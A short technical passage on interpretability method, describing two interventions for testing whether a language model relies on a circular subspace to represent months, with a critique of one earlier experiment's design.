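Testing whether a model uses the circular subspace requires two interventions. For the prompt "four months from January", the first moves January to August's position on the circle and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. If the model relies on the circle, its answer should change from May to December. Engels and colleagues instead replaced the rest of the vector with its average. This shows that the circle is enough to set the starting month, but not that the model depends on it when other information is available. The second intervention removes the subspace and checks whether the model can still answer. If it can, the month may also be represented in higher-frequency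 waves, in a decimal code, or at another token. Changing a random subspace of the same size shows how much of either effect comes from disturbing the vector at all.
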